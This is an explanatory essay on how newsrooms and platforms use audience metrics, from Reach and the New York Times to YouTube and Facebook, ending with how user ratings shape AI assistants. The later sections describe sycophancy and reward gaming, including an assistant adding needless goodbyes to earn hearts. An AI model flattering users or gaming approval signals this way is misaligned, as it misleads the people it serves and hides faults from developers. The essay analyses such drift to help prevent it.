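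In July 2026 Reach changed direction again, for commercial reasons. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*, reports that visits from Google had fallen by 55% and the audience of Reach's websites by 40%. The chief executive, Piers North, said the company would concentrate on original content and subscriptions, but did not say whether it would drop individual targets. Page views had become a poor guide even to the company's income, because revenue per thousand views rose by 49% while the audience shrank.

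Other publishers are still moving the opposite way. In May 2026 Valnet, which owns a large group of entertainment sites, gave 30 freelance writers at one of them, TheGamer, a contract with no base fee. Writers who upload their own articles get $8 per thousand clicks, according to Waugh (2026), *Confusion and anger as publisher moves journalists to pay-per-click contracts*. Valnet had previously paid them mainly by the number of articles, with small bonuses for high traffic, so the Kenyan site made almost exactly the same change in 2017. A former editor of TheGamer told Waugh that writers would earn about half as much as before, which is also what happened in Kenya.

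## Limiting who sees the numbers

A publisher that stops paying writers by traffic can keep showing them the traffic counts, or it can hide the counts from writers and have other staff decide how to use them. An editor might check traffic before moving a story up the homepage, while the reporter who wrote it would never learn how many people read it.

Limiting who sees metrics is different from having none. In the print era, nobody at a newspaper knew how many people read each article. The historian Robert Darnton, who reported for The New York Times in the 1960s, recalled, "We really wrote for one another" (quoted in Christin, 2014, *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*).

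Limiting who sees the numbers also differs from showing them to everyone without tying pay to them. In the newsroom of La Tercera, a Chilean daily, two large Chartbeat screens hung where every digital journalist could see them. The reward for a popular story was the feeling of having beaten a colleague. *Popularity-driven Metrics* (Dodds, de Vreese and colleagues, 2023) describes journalists joking as their stories moved up and down the list, and gloating when one stayed in the top three.

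Few publishers have hidden traffic numbers from their own reporters. Digiday's *Why top digital publishers are betting on data dashboards for reporters* calls the practice a rarity and names The Verge, a technology site, as an example. The best-documented case is The New York Times.

### The New York Times, 2011 to 2015

Petre interviewed 20 people at the Times over these years. The paper subscribed to Chartbeat and Google Analytics but generally let only editors, not reporters, open them. The exceptions were mostly online staff, such as web producers, who were often quite junior. Editors used the figures as they saw fit and rarely gave them much weight for ordinary news stories. Reporters' yearly evaluations counted stories on the front page of the printed paper and ignored online traffic.

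One reason for the restriction was to protect news judgement. A reporter told Petre that choosing stories by readership would lead to a lot of articles about Angelina Jolie. But most people said this was unlikely at a paper whose whole culture opposed it. Petre thinks the fear that people would misread the numbers mattered more. One staff member wondered whether the difference between 425,000 hits and 372,000 meant anything. Editors already disliked some of the conclusions reporters drew from the public list of most-emailed articles. Reporters whose stories topped the list would ask for a place on the homepage.

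Editors' authority was also at stake, because reporters who saw traffic figures had another way to judge their work besides their editor's opinion. When only the editor saw the figures, reporters had to rely on the editor's interpretation of them.

Editors used their access to the numbers to persuade reporters. One editor had assigned three reporters to a World Series game, two for the printed paper and one for its baseball blog. The reporter assigned to the blog was unhappy, so the editor asked an analyst for old traffic figures to show that the blog would bring a bigger audience than print. "If I need to prove a point, I go there," another editor said of the data. The figures were accurate, but a reporter who hears numbers only when an editor wants something gets a very biased sample.

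Reporters got some data anyway, through what Petre calls a black market. One looked over the shoulder of a web producer who had a Chartbeat account. Others followed their stories with free tools that track links and social media posts, and a few still had access from previous jobs at the paper. The Times's 2014 Innovation Report, an internal study of the paper's digital problems, argued for sharing the data more widely because reporters were already getting scraps of it and were more likely to misread them without the full figures and some training. If the report was right, the restriction was causing some of the confusion that editors hoped it would prevent.

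Petre could not observe the Times newsroom, so her account rests on what people told her. It is good evidence about motives and workarounds, but it can't show whether the paper's journalism was better because reporters didn't see their traffic.

The Times dropped the policy in September 2015, when it opened an in-house dashboard called Stela to the whole newsroom. According to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is trying to narrow the distance between reporters* (2016), take-up was slow for a month or two, but by July 2016 Stela had 1,300 users a month, including some in marketing and product teams. It showed page views, where readers came from, how many were subscribers, and which social media posts had done best. Its developers chose not to give stories an overall score. One of the most common questions from new users was "Is this number good?", much the same puzzle that had worried editors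 under the old policy.

In 2018 Kathy Zhang, an analytics manager at The New York Times, described the paper's new position in its article *Metrics Are Everywhere in Media. Here's How They Help*. The Times aimed to be "data informed rather than data driven", and page views did not dictate coverage. The paper had moved from restricting who saw the numbers to relying on people to use them well.

### Why writers in New York worried less than writers in Paris

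Restricting access makes sense if writers who see a number will chase it. *Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) compared two news websites that used Chartbeat, one in New York and one in Paris, and found that whether writers do so depends a great deal on the newsroom. At the New York site, editors made significant decisions using metrics, while staff writers were relatively unconcerned. At the Paris site, editors were conflicted about metrics and writers fixated on them.

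One might expect the reverse, because heavy state subsidies for the news media leave French newsrooms under less commercial pressure (Stanford News, *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you*, 2018).

Christin's explanation is partly historical. American newspapers separated journalism from business early in the twentieth century, and reporters learned to treat audience figures as the business side's concern. French journalists saw themselves as intellectuals taking part in public debate, and they took a large readership as a sign that they mattered. A Sydney Review of Books essay on Christin's later book gives the example of a story that gets 10,000 clicks. A New York writer could see this as a market success unrelated to the quality of the writing, while a Parisian could see it as proof of having reached and educated the public.

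The two offices were also organised differently. The New York site had a clear hierarchy, with rules that separated editorial judgements from commercial ones, and prestige went to people who wrote long, slow pieces. In Paris the rules were vague, and the same people had to meet both editorial and commercial standards.

If this account is right, someone whose job openly includes the site's commercial health should handle the numbers, and writers need another measure of success that they respect, such as the front page at the Times. Without access to the dashboard, the Paris writers would have had no clear sign of how they were doing, and they would probably have gone looking for figures, as some Times reporters did.

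Two newsrooms in different countries differ in many ways, though, and nationality can't fully explain their attitudes to metrics. Gawker was also in New York, and its writers, whose jobs depended on traffic, watched it anxiously. Writers' claims of indifference also call for some caution. In the 2014 article, based on more than 400 hours of observation at six publications, Christin reported that many writers who said they didn't care about page views almost always checked whether they were in the top ten. And in *Angèle Christin*, a review of the book, Møller Hartley (2020) points out that the book doesn't settle whether the two attitudes to metrics led to different journalism.

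### What traffic figures do to an editor's choices

Ethnography can't easily isolate the effect of seeing a number. Lamot and Van Aelst (2019), in *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, isolated this effect with an experiment on 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The journalists imagined running their outlet's website and ranked five invented headlines by prominence. Four were the same for everyone. The fifth was either hard news, about whether young people could easily find jobs, or soft news, about whether a popular television show would return, and each had a positive and a negative version. Some journalists saw a replica Chartbeat display showing rising traffic for the fifth story, others saw one showing falling traffic, and a control group saw no traffic data.

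The researchers scored the headline's position from 1 (least prominent) to 5 (most prominent). The television story averaged 1.64 without traffic data and 2.52 with rising traffic, a gain of nearly one place. With falling traffic it averaged 1.38, a small drop, but it had little room to fall. The unemployment story's score barely changed in either case, and the effect of traffic was not significant.

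So the numbers changed people's decisions even though nobody stood to gain from them. But they mattered most where the journalists had weak opinions, and even a television story with rising traffic ended up, on average, below the middle of the page. By the study's measure of effect size, whether a headline was hard or soft news mattered about five times as much as its traffic. Moving a piece of entertainment news up one place because readers like it also seems to do little harm.

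The evidence for a contrast between hard and soft news is weaker than it looks. It comes from only one topic of each kind, with about eleven journalists for each of the twelve combinations of headline and traffic. When Lamot and Van Aelst also controlled for the journalists' experience and how often they saw analytics at work, the contrast was no longer statistically significant.

Journalists who rarely saw analytics seemed as easily swayed by them as the rest, although a sample this small could miss a moderate difference. If the result holds, keeping traffic figures from reporters doesn't make them less susceptible, and a reporter who later becomes a homepage editor will respond to the figures like everyone else.

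A larger experiment points in a similar direction. Riemann and Ehrlich (2025), in *Up or Out?*, asked 412 German-speaking journalists about removing published articles from view. The journalists were more likely to keep an article visible if it had high figures, and they removed service journalism, such as consumer advice, more readily than politics or culture.

On real homepages, the effect of popularity looks smaller. In *On Metrics-Driven Homepages*, Zamith (2016) followed the sites of 14 large American newspapers for two months, measuring popularity by their public lists of most-viewed stories. The popular stories and the prominent ones were largely different, and popularity had only limited effects on where a story appeared later or how soon it disappeared from the top of the page. Lee, Lewis and Powers had earlier found that clicks affected later placement on three news sites taken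 together, but Zamith notes that the effect was positive at one site, absent at another and negative at the third. A negative effect can make sense, because an editor can reasonably decide that most readers have already seen a popular story and give its place to something new.

These studies are observational, and a big news event will raise both clicks and prominence whatever editors think of metrics. They also cover only how editors arrange stories that are already written. Still, they give little support to the fear that editors who can see traffic will simply follow it.

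### How the numbers reach reporters who never look

Restrictions were looser in the American local newsrooms studied in *Clickbait Crime News?* (Ben-Menachem, 2026). The paper draws on interviews with 58 crime journalists, ten of them editors, in 40 newsrooms between 2022 and 2024. Many reporters could have looked at their figures but chose not to, and one court reporter didn't know how to log in. Editors encouraged reporters not to look. One editor had previously worked under what staff called the Hunger Games board, a screen that showed each reporter's name in a box that grew or shrank with their share of the traffic. He now preferred to watch the metrics himself and talk to reporters about how to do the job.

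Another editor explained that managers still gave editors traffic goals for their reporters, but that telling a reporter to bring in 200,000 clicks in a month never went well. So the editor tried to assign some stories that would get the clicks and leave room for stories the reporter cared about. The reporter could then feel guided by news judgement alone, even though the traffic goal influenced their assignments.

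Metrics had a much blunter effect in some newsrooms, where editors used them to decide to stop covering most car crashes, missing people, robberies and non-fatal shootings. One newsroom took a reporter off the courts, regardless of the reporter's own attitude to metrics, because two stories a week drew about 1,500 views in total, which it considered too few to justify the position.

One editor, whose team had the best numbers in the newsroom, kept running stories about conditions in local jails, knowing that few people would read them. The editor could do this because the team had traffic to spare. Crime is popular, and another editor observed that a team covering school boards would have been less lucky. Ben-Menachem interviewed only people on the crime beat, and only a quarter of those approached agreed to take part, so other teams probably have less traffic to spare.

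Restricting access to the figures therefore blocks one way they can influence the work. A reporter who doesn't see them can't study which phrases or subjects bring in readers and adjust each story accordingly. But an editor who does see them can still change the work through assignments and cuts. These changes are less precise, and they leave room for someone to decide that a story matters despite low readership.

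### Keeping user feedback out of training

The reward signal changes a language model during training even though the model never sees a dashboard and may have no information about where the scores came from. Hiding approval ratings from the model would achieve nothing if those ratings were part of its reward. A number that affects neither the reward nor the choice of training examples can't change the model during training, however many people in the company watch it.

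The nearest equivalent of the old Times policy is therefore a rule that developers may collect thumbs ratings, hearts and return rates, watch them for signs of trouble, and consult them before a release, but may not use them as a reward. The developers are in the editors' position and the model is in the reporters'. The rule also has to cover training examples, because a team that trains the model to imitate conversations chosen because users liked them is still training it on approval.

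OpenAI and Meta have both described doing the opposite and using ratings to train reward models, OpenAI with thumbs and Meta with hearts. Those accounts date from 2025 and concern particular models, so they may not reflect what either company does now. Users can't tell from the product either, because a thumbs-up button looks the same whether the company uses the ratings for monitoring or for training.

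Keeping user ratings out of the reward mainly protects against narrow tricks, such as the needless goodbyes of Meta's assistant. Without hearts in the reward, nothing would have pushed the model towards that habit. The ratings also remain more useful as a warning. If approval jumps after an update that nobody trained to win approval, the developers have a real finding to investigate.

The rule would remove one source of pressure towards sycophancy but leave another, because paid raters can also prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one.

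It would also lose information. Users ask about things no rater has thought of, in languages and specialised fields the raters may not know, and a thumbs-down may be the only sign that an answer failed. Reporters at the Times had a similar complaint. One wanted to know at which paragraph readers gave up, information that could make someone a better writer.

Developers can recover some of this by reading badly rated conversations, working out what went wrong, and writing new training examples that show a correct answer. They then use user feedback to find the problem, but decide for themselves what would count as fixing it. This is slow and expensive, and they will miss any pattern too faint to notice in the conversations they have time to read.

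### How approval comes back through the release decision

Suppose a company follows the rule strictly, so that no user's rating ever enters a reward, but it trains five candidate models and releases the one with the highest approval in an A/B test. Assume that approval is the sum of usefulness and flattery, that the two vary independently and by the same amount among the candidates, and that the test measures approval perfectly. The winner will then be, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the average candidate in both usefulness and flattery. If each new set of five candidates starts from the previous winner and varies by the same amount, flattery will rise by about eight of the original standard deviations over ten releases.

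The example shows that selection can produce a steady drift, which a company could not detect from approval figures alone because usefulness rises at the same rate. Real candidates may differ less than those in the example, and companies look at more than approval.

Selecting among candidates still shapes a model much less than training does. A choice among five candidates carries at most 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of five), so ten such choices carry about 23. That is enough to favour the warmer candidate repeatedly, but far too little to teach a model an elaborate habit that none of the candidates had. Meta's reward model, by contrast, learned from a million examples and then scored answers throughout training. Reserving feedback for monitoring and release decisions should therefore do more to prevent strange, specific tricks than to prevent a gradual increase in flattery.

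The calculation assumes that the developers learn only which candidate won the test. In practice they will want to know why. If they notice that users preferred the model with the friendlier tone, they may write friendlier examples for the next model or tell raters to value warmth, and far more than 2.3 bits will have passed from users' ratings into training. Like the crime editors' assignments, these changes can look like professional judgement to anyone who doesn't know what prompted them.

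A company could hide the detailed results from the people who design the training. The Times's experience suggests this would be hard to keep up, because colleagues talk, old accounts keep working, and people whose work depends on a number will try to find it. Hiding the results would also stop the designers from learning about real faults. A rule about which data may enter the reward is easier to enforce, since software can check it. The company can also keep a written record of every training change made in response to approval figures, so that reviewers can see how often the ratings revealed a fault and how often they only reflected what users enjoyed.

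## Replacing clicks with time, interactions and surveys

Even when reporters can't see traffic figures, editors and the software that ranks feeds still rely on some metric. If that metric is clicks, they reward whatever gets people to click. The most common remedy is to replace clicks with a better metric.

An imperfect replacement for clicks is worth having if the easiest way to raise it does less harm than the easiest way to raise clicks. A misleading headline gets full credit under a click count as soon as a reader clicks, but only a few seconds' credit under a count of reading time, because the reader leaves. People will still try to raise the number, but they now have to hold readers' attention to do it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the employer has begun to measure part of the neglected task.

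Adding surveys and measures of quality to ranking may not shrink a platform's audience, either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence after a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It concludes that ranking by predicted engagement brings users back, and that adding these other signals can bring back more of them.

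The objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that once a platform rewards reading time, people will learn to stretch it, and the platform will soon need another replacement. Which side is right depends on whether gaming shrank after each change of metric or only shifted to the new one.

### Chartbeat's better numbers

When Petre observed Chartbeat in 2013 and early 2014, its staff were preparing a new dashboard. It showed engaged time and recirculation, and it sorted visitors into new, returning and loyal because the company wanted newsrooms to build a regular audience. Staff also took care not to offend editors, so the dashboard made no suggestions about which stories to cover or where to place them. They often retold the story of a rival product that had recommended placing the singer Katy Perry above a newly elected pope on the website of The Sun, a British tabloid.

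Chartbeat's employees knew that their clients watched traffic more closely than engaged time. When Petre asked one of them whether engaged time was the reason editors found the tool addictive, the employee replied, "I wish I could say yes, but no," and explained that editors watched the traffic dial because they worried constantly about traffic. Another employee, who wrote for the company's blog, admitted to watching the dial too and feeling a thrill when a fourth reader arrived.

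Chartbeat also had a commercial reason to keep the dial. Although it wanted newsrooms to look beyond the number of concurrent visitors, it charged each client according to a cap on that number. When a site went over its cap, the dial stuck at the maximum, and some clients then paid for a higher cap. One client with a cap of 2,000 said that whenever the dial read 1,999, her team imagined that the true figure was 2,450 or 5,150.

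Petre doesn't report anyone gaming engaged time. Chartbeat displayed this better metric, but nobody at Gawker had a reason to game it, because Gawker based both the bonus and the $20 ceiling on unique visitors.

A subscription newspaper has more reason to act on such measures. The Reuters Institute's *Editorial Analytics*, which draws on more than 30 interviews from late 2015 and early 2016, describes a dashboard that the Financial Times was building to reduce its reliance on page views. The dashboard combined time spent, recirculation, articles read per visit and number of comments. *Editorial Analytics* also rejects the hope of a single "god metric". The report can't show whether the journalism improved, because the Reuters Institute picked its cases as examples of good practice and spoke mainly to the people who ran the tools.

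### YouTube moves from clicks to minutes

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks. When the company explained that year why it was stopping, it cited "cleavage thumbnails". In a later account, it described a tennis fan who wants highlights from Wimbledon, clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how much they added to viewing time, and in October it extended the change to search.

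Views fell by 20% at once. This would be consistent with losing many clicks that people regretted, but viewers who watch longer videos also get through fewer of them. Accounts of total watch time conflict. YouTube said in 2012 that it rose immediately across the site. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it fell, while the average viewing of a video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% fall in views and a 17% rise in minutes per view would leave total watch time about 7% lower, which fits Softpedia's account better, though the two figures may not cover the same weeks.

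YouTube's later growth doesn't establish whether switching to watch time helped. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, YouTube said watch time kept rising by 50% a year, but online video was booming everywhere and there was no comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's later account as evidence of a long-term gain in retention, but that account gives no retention figure.

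Within months, some creators made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic would work, because it was counting how much a video contributed to the whole viewing session, including what people watched next. If the system worked that way, padding was likely to fail, because a bored viewer who closed the site would end the session. But YouTube was trying to discourage these tactics, and it published no figures on whether padding worked.

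Some of the gaming of metrics moved from thumbnails into the videos themselves. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* summarises a September 2026 interview in which Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, described people who stay with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. The gaming probably also became less common, because keeping someone waiting for ten minutes takes more skill than choosing a lurid thumbnail, and a video that manages it usually has some worthwhile content.

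The advantage over clicks is clearest in title testing, which YouTube has offered to creators since December 2025. Its tool picks the title with the most watch time per impression, which is the minutes watched divided by the number of times people saw the title. Suppose 10% of the people who see a misleading title click on it and watch for one minute on average, while 5% of those who see an honest title click on it and watch for four. The misleading title scores 0.1 minutes per impression and the honest one 0.2. A test that counts only clicks, like the headline tests at The Washington Post, would pick the misleading title.

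Watch time can go up even when viewers feel they wasted their evening, so YouTube also surveys them. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never see or answer the survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have rated the video. YouTube checks the predictions against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

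Outsiders can't tell how much the surveys count. YouTube now names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals, and Beaupré said that the weight on each signal varies by person and device, and over time for the same person. He gave no data, and his interviewer was a YouTube employee. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. For news and science, YouTube lets assessments by human evaluators overrule the surveys because, it points out, someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

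### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook had already had some success using time as a check on clicks. In 2014 it began to treat readers returning quickly from an article as a sign that the headline had disappointed them. According to HeraldNet's *You won’t believe what Facebook is changing now*, clickbait became much rarer as a result, though the article gave no figures.

Facebook made a far bigger change in January 2018. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) said the company wanted the News Feed to be "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being and that he expected time on the site to fall. Declining engagement was another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey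 and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that employees feared people would eventually leave.

The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries. According to the California television station KEYT, respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the form of the interaction.

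The switch worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time on the site had fallen, as predicted, the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. There is less evidence that users benefited. Cunningham and colleagues list two internal comparisons between people on the new ranking and people Facebook had kept on the old one. In one, 0.5% more people on the new ranking reported the highest level of satisfaction. The other, a survey of 100,000 people, showed no difference in well-being.

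Publishers and politicians found that Facebook's new algorithm counted arguments as conversation. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

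These critics all had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, and a party can use an algorithm as an excuse for its own nasty campaigning. But they complained independently, and Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion from company records, finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. An outside report from 2019, described by Nieman Lab (2021), also found that the change had pushed up stories about abortion, religion and guns. The new metric therefore seems to have made gaming by publishers and parties worse, even though posts from close friends became more trustworthy.

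### How Facebook changed the weights

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, describes the weight Facebook gave the angry emoji. Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news, and staff proposed several times to give these reactions less weight. The weights changed as follows, in multiples of a like.

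| Reaction | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love, sad | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline is misleading because Facebook had given the high weight to all five new emoji, not just anger. The Post's own numbers support the objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times. At five points each, that comes to about 2 billion points for anger and 55 billion for love.

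Comments counted for more than reactions. For example, the algorithm might expect a photo of a new baby to get 60 likes, 10 loves and 2 significant comments, and an attack on a politician to get 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 significant comments. With one point for a like, five for any other reaction and 30 for a significant comment, and leaving out the multipliers for friends, the photo scores 170 and the attack 420. Under the reaction weights of September 2020, which gave two points for a love and none for an angry reaction, the photo scores 140 and the attack 320. Of those 320 points, 300 come from people arguing in the comments.

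Even so, cutting the weight of angry reactions to zero helped. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of the reductions. Angry reactions made up a tiny share of all the points but were concentrated on the worst posts, which would explain how Facebook could stop counting them without people using it less.

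Facebook made or planned similar changes to remove other easy ways of raising a post's score. A single-character comment, such as a full stop, had been worth 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed until Facebook stopped counting them. The internal notes that Gizmodo published include plans to exclude spam comments, bullying and posts that beg for engagement.

Facebook was much slower to change the part of the formula that people were using most. The algorithm also gave a post extra credit for the comments and shares it was predicted to get further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, removing this credit for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in the spring of 2020. But according to an internal memo, when the team proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg would not launch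 it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted the metric to improve users' well-being, but two years later it was rejecting improvements because they lowered the metric. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 the company removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Using any of these numbers means inferring what people want from what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this inference on Twitter in February 2023, when its algorithm ranked tweets by the chance that a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way. They recruited 806 users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts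 the user followed. Each user then saw both sets of tweets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.) Participants said they liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses, so for political tweets, at least, engagement did not match what people said they wanted.

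Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's feed. It had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A variant that favored the less hostile of equally rated tweets reduced those attacks too, without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side.

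Nobody ever used this third feed. Milli and colleagues assembled it from about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison between the algorithm and the chronological feed is stronger evidence, because the team registered it in advance and used tweets that participants could really have seen.

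### Surveys inside the ranking system

By early 2024, five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were ranking posts partly by predicted answers to survey questions. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12% by adding predicted answers to "is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Participants in the workshop said that "worth your time" sets a low bar and that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. A company can game the survey by trying out wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted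 to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys helps retention. Meta has since published two experiments. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the first, in which Meta asked a random sample of viewers how well a short video matched their interests and trained a model to predict their answers. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's old rules. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%, while violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%.

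The survey ratings are the least informative of these results. Meta had trained the model on the same survey question, so ratings were bound to improve if the model worked at all. The fall in violations is independent of the survey, but very small.

In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared that question with "worth your time" and a new one about how likely people were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one shown. They collected between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each question in 18 countries and tried to predict who would come back the next day. Knowing a person's answer to the new question raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%, while answers to the other two did not improve it significantly.

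When Bakhshi and colleagues built the new question into the ranking of a video feed for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. The gains in quality were bigger. Reported content fell by 1.4%, and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. These are believable improvements, and modest ones. (The 5.2% rise in engagement on Reels looks enormous beside them, but Meta gives neither a margin of error nor a definition of engagement there.)

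The new question succeeded, but it asks people to predict whether they will return to the platform, and someone who wishes they could stop scrolling can truthfully answer "very likely". "Worth your time" is closer to what a user might care about, but it failed the test because the test was about retention.

### Why some measures are harder to game

None of the survey experiments can show whether creators would learn to game the surveys. An A/B test gives the new ranking to some viewers, but creators publish for everyone, and most viewers still have the old ranking. In two weeks, creators have little reason to change what they make and little chance to notice that they should. Facebook's tests of August 2018 looked encouraging because they recorded how users reacted to posts, but Peretti's email a few months later did not, because it described how publishers had reacted to the formula. The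 Goodhart objection is largely about how publishers and creators react, so a good result in an A/B test is weak evidence against it.

How hard a behaviour is to fake does seem to matter. A click takes a reader almost no effort, and a creator needs only a thumbnail to get it. Twenty minutes of viewing takes up time that people won't keep giving for nothing. Facebook got this wrong with comments. It weighted them heavily because writing one takes effort, but gave 15 points even to a comment containing only a full stop. Cunningham and colleagues found that platforms agree that longer comments and deliberate acts, such as bookmarking a post, predict whether a user will stay better than quick responses do. But angry people also go to a lot of trouble, so effort shows that someone cares without showing that they are better off.

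Delayed measures help for a different reason. A creator controls what happens during a video but has much less influence on what the viewer does afterwards, so a session is harder to pad than a clip. Delayed measures are also harder for the company to use. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no agreed way to work out which weights would maximise long-term retention, because the experiments have to be large, long and numerous.

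The best protection is probably a measure that is independent of the people whose work is being ranked. Anyone can rally supporters to comment on a post or report an opponent's, and a 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found Twitter users rallying others to use the reporting tools this way. In a random survey, the platform decides who answers and when, so rallying supporters doesn't help. Some platforms get a similar effect by giving more credit to posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which a party can't achieve by mobilising only its own side.

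Platforms lose some of this independence when they scale a survey up. Few people answer, so the ranking has to use predicted answers, and the models make these predictions largely from engagement. Meta's model for Reels takes the main system's forecasts of users' behaviour as its inputs. A creator who finds a trick for getting likes may therefore raise the predicted survey score too, even if no viewer has answered a survey. The predictions are also rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in them.

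A company that keeps collecting new survey answers and holds them out of training, as YouTube does, can tell when its predictions have drifted from what people say, but not whether it is asking a poor question. In Meta's experiment with its assistant, real hearts rose along with predicted hearts, so checking against new hearts would not have caught the needless goodbyes. Meta would have had to ask a random sample of users a different question, such as whether the conversation had ended before they were finished.

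## What user satisfaction measures in an AI assistant

Besides hearts, thumbs, votes, surveys and return visits, a company can look for signs of satisfaction in the conversation itself. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation and the tone of the user's next message. A second model can read the whole exchange and estimate from such signs how satisfied the user was. The company can sometimes also see what happened to work the assistant produced, such as whether a programmer kept its code.

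In the table below, the last column is an inference from how each signal works, not an experimental result.

| Signal | Who gives it | How often | When | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users who feel like reacting | Rarely | Usually just after reading | Pleasing, confident answers and few refusals |
| Vote between two answers | Users whom the company asks to compare | When the company asks | Before acting on either answer | Whichever answer looks better on a quick reading |
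| Return the next day | Every user, unprompted | Always | A day later | Usefulness, but also habit and unfinished business |
| Survey | Users who agree to answer | When the company asks | Whenever the company chooses, even weeks later | Depends on the question |
| Satisfaction inferred by a model | A model that reads the conversation | As often as the company runs it | During or after the conversation | Conversations that end in thanks |
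| Task outcome, such as kept code | The user's later actions | Only where the product can see the result | Minutes to months later | Work that succeeds, or whose faults stay hidden |

Early signals are the easiest to train on because each belongs to a particular answer. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict, since it comes late and may have little to do with any one response. Someone may return tomorrow because of today's third answer, or because they have another form to fill in. This difficulty pushes companies towards signals that arrive before the user has found out whether the answer was any good. Han and colleagues also write that the choice of signal "often begins with 'vibes'", and that they check the signal's quality later by looking at what the trained models do.

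Task outcomes seem to be the best of the six, because an assistant's charm doesn't affect whether its code crashes. They can still miss problems, since a programmer can keep code with a security hole that nobody notices for a year. Many conversations, such as one about whether to leave a husband, also produce nothing that a company could check.

### The case for listening to users

Han and colleagues object that training on the verdicts of hired raters optimises "proxy preferences defined by researchers", which may not match what ordinary users care about. A hired rater can judge the grammar and tone of a letter to a landlord, but only the tenant who asked for it knows that the landlord is also their uncle and that the letter must not strain the family relationship.

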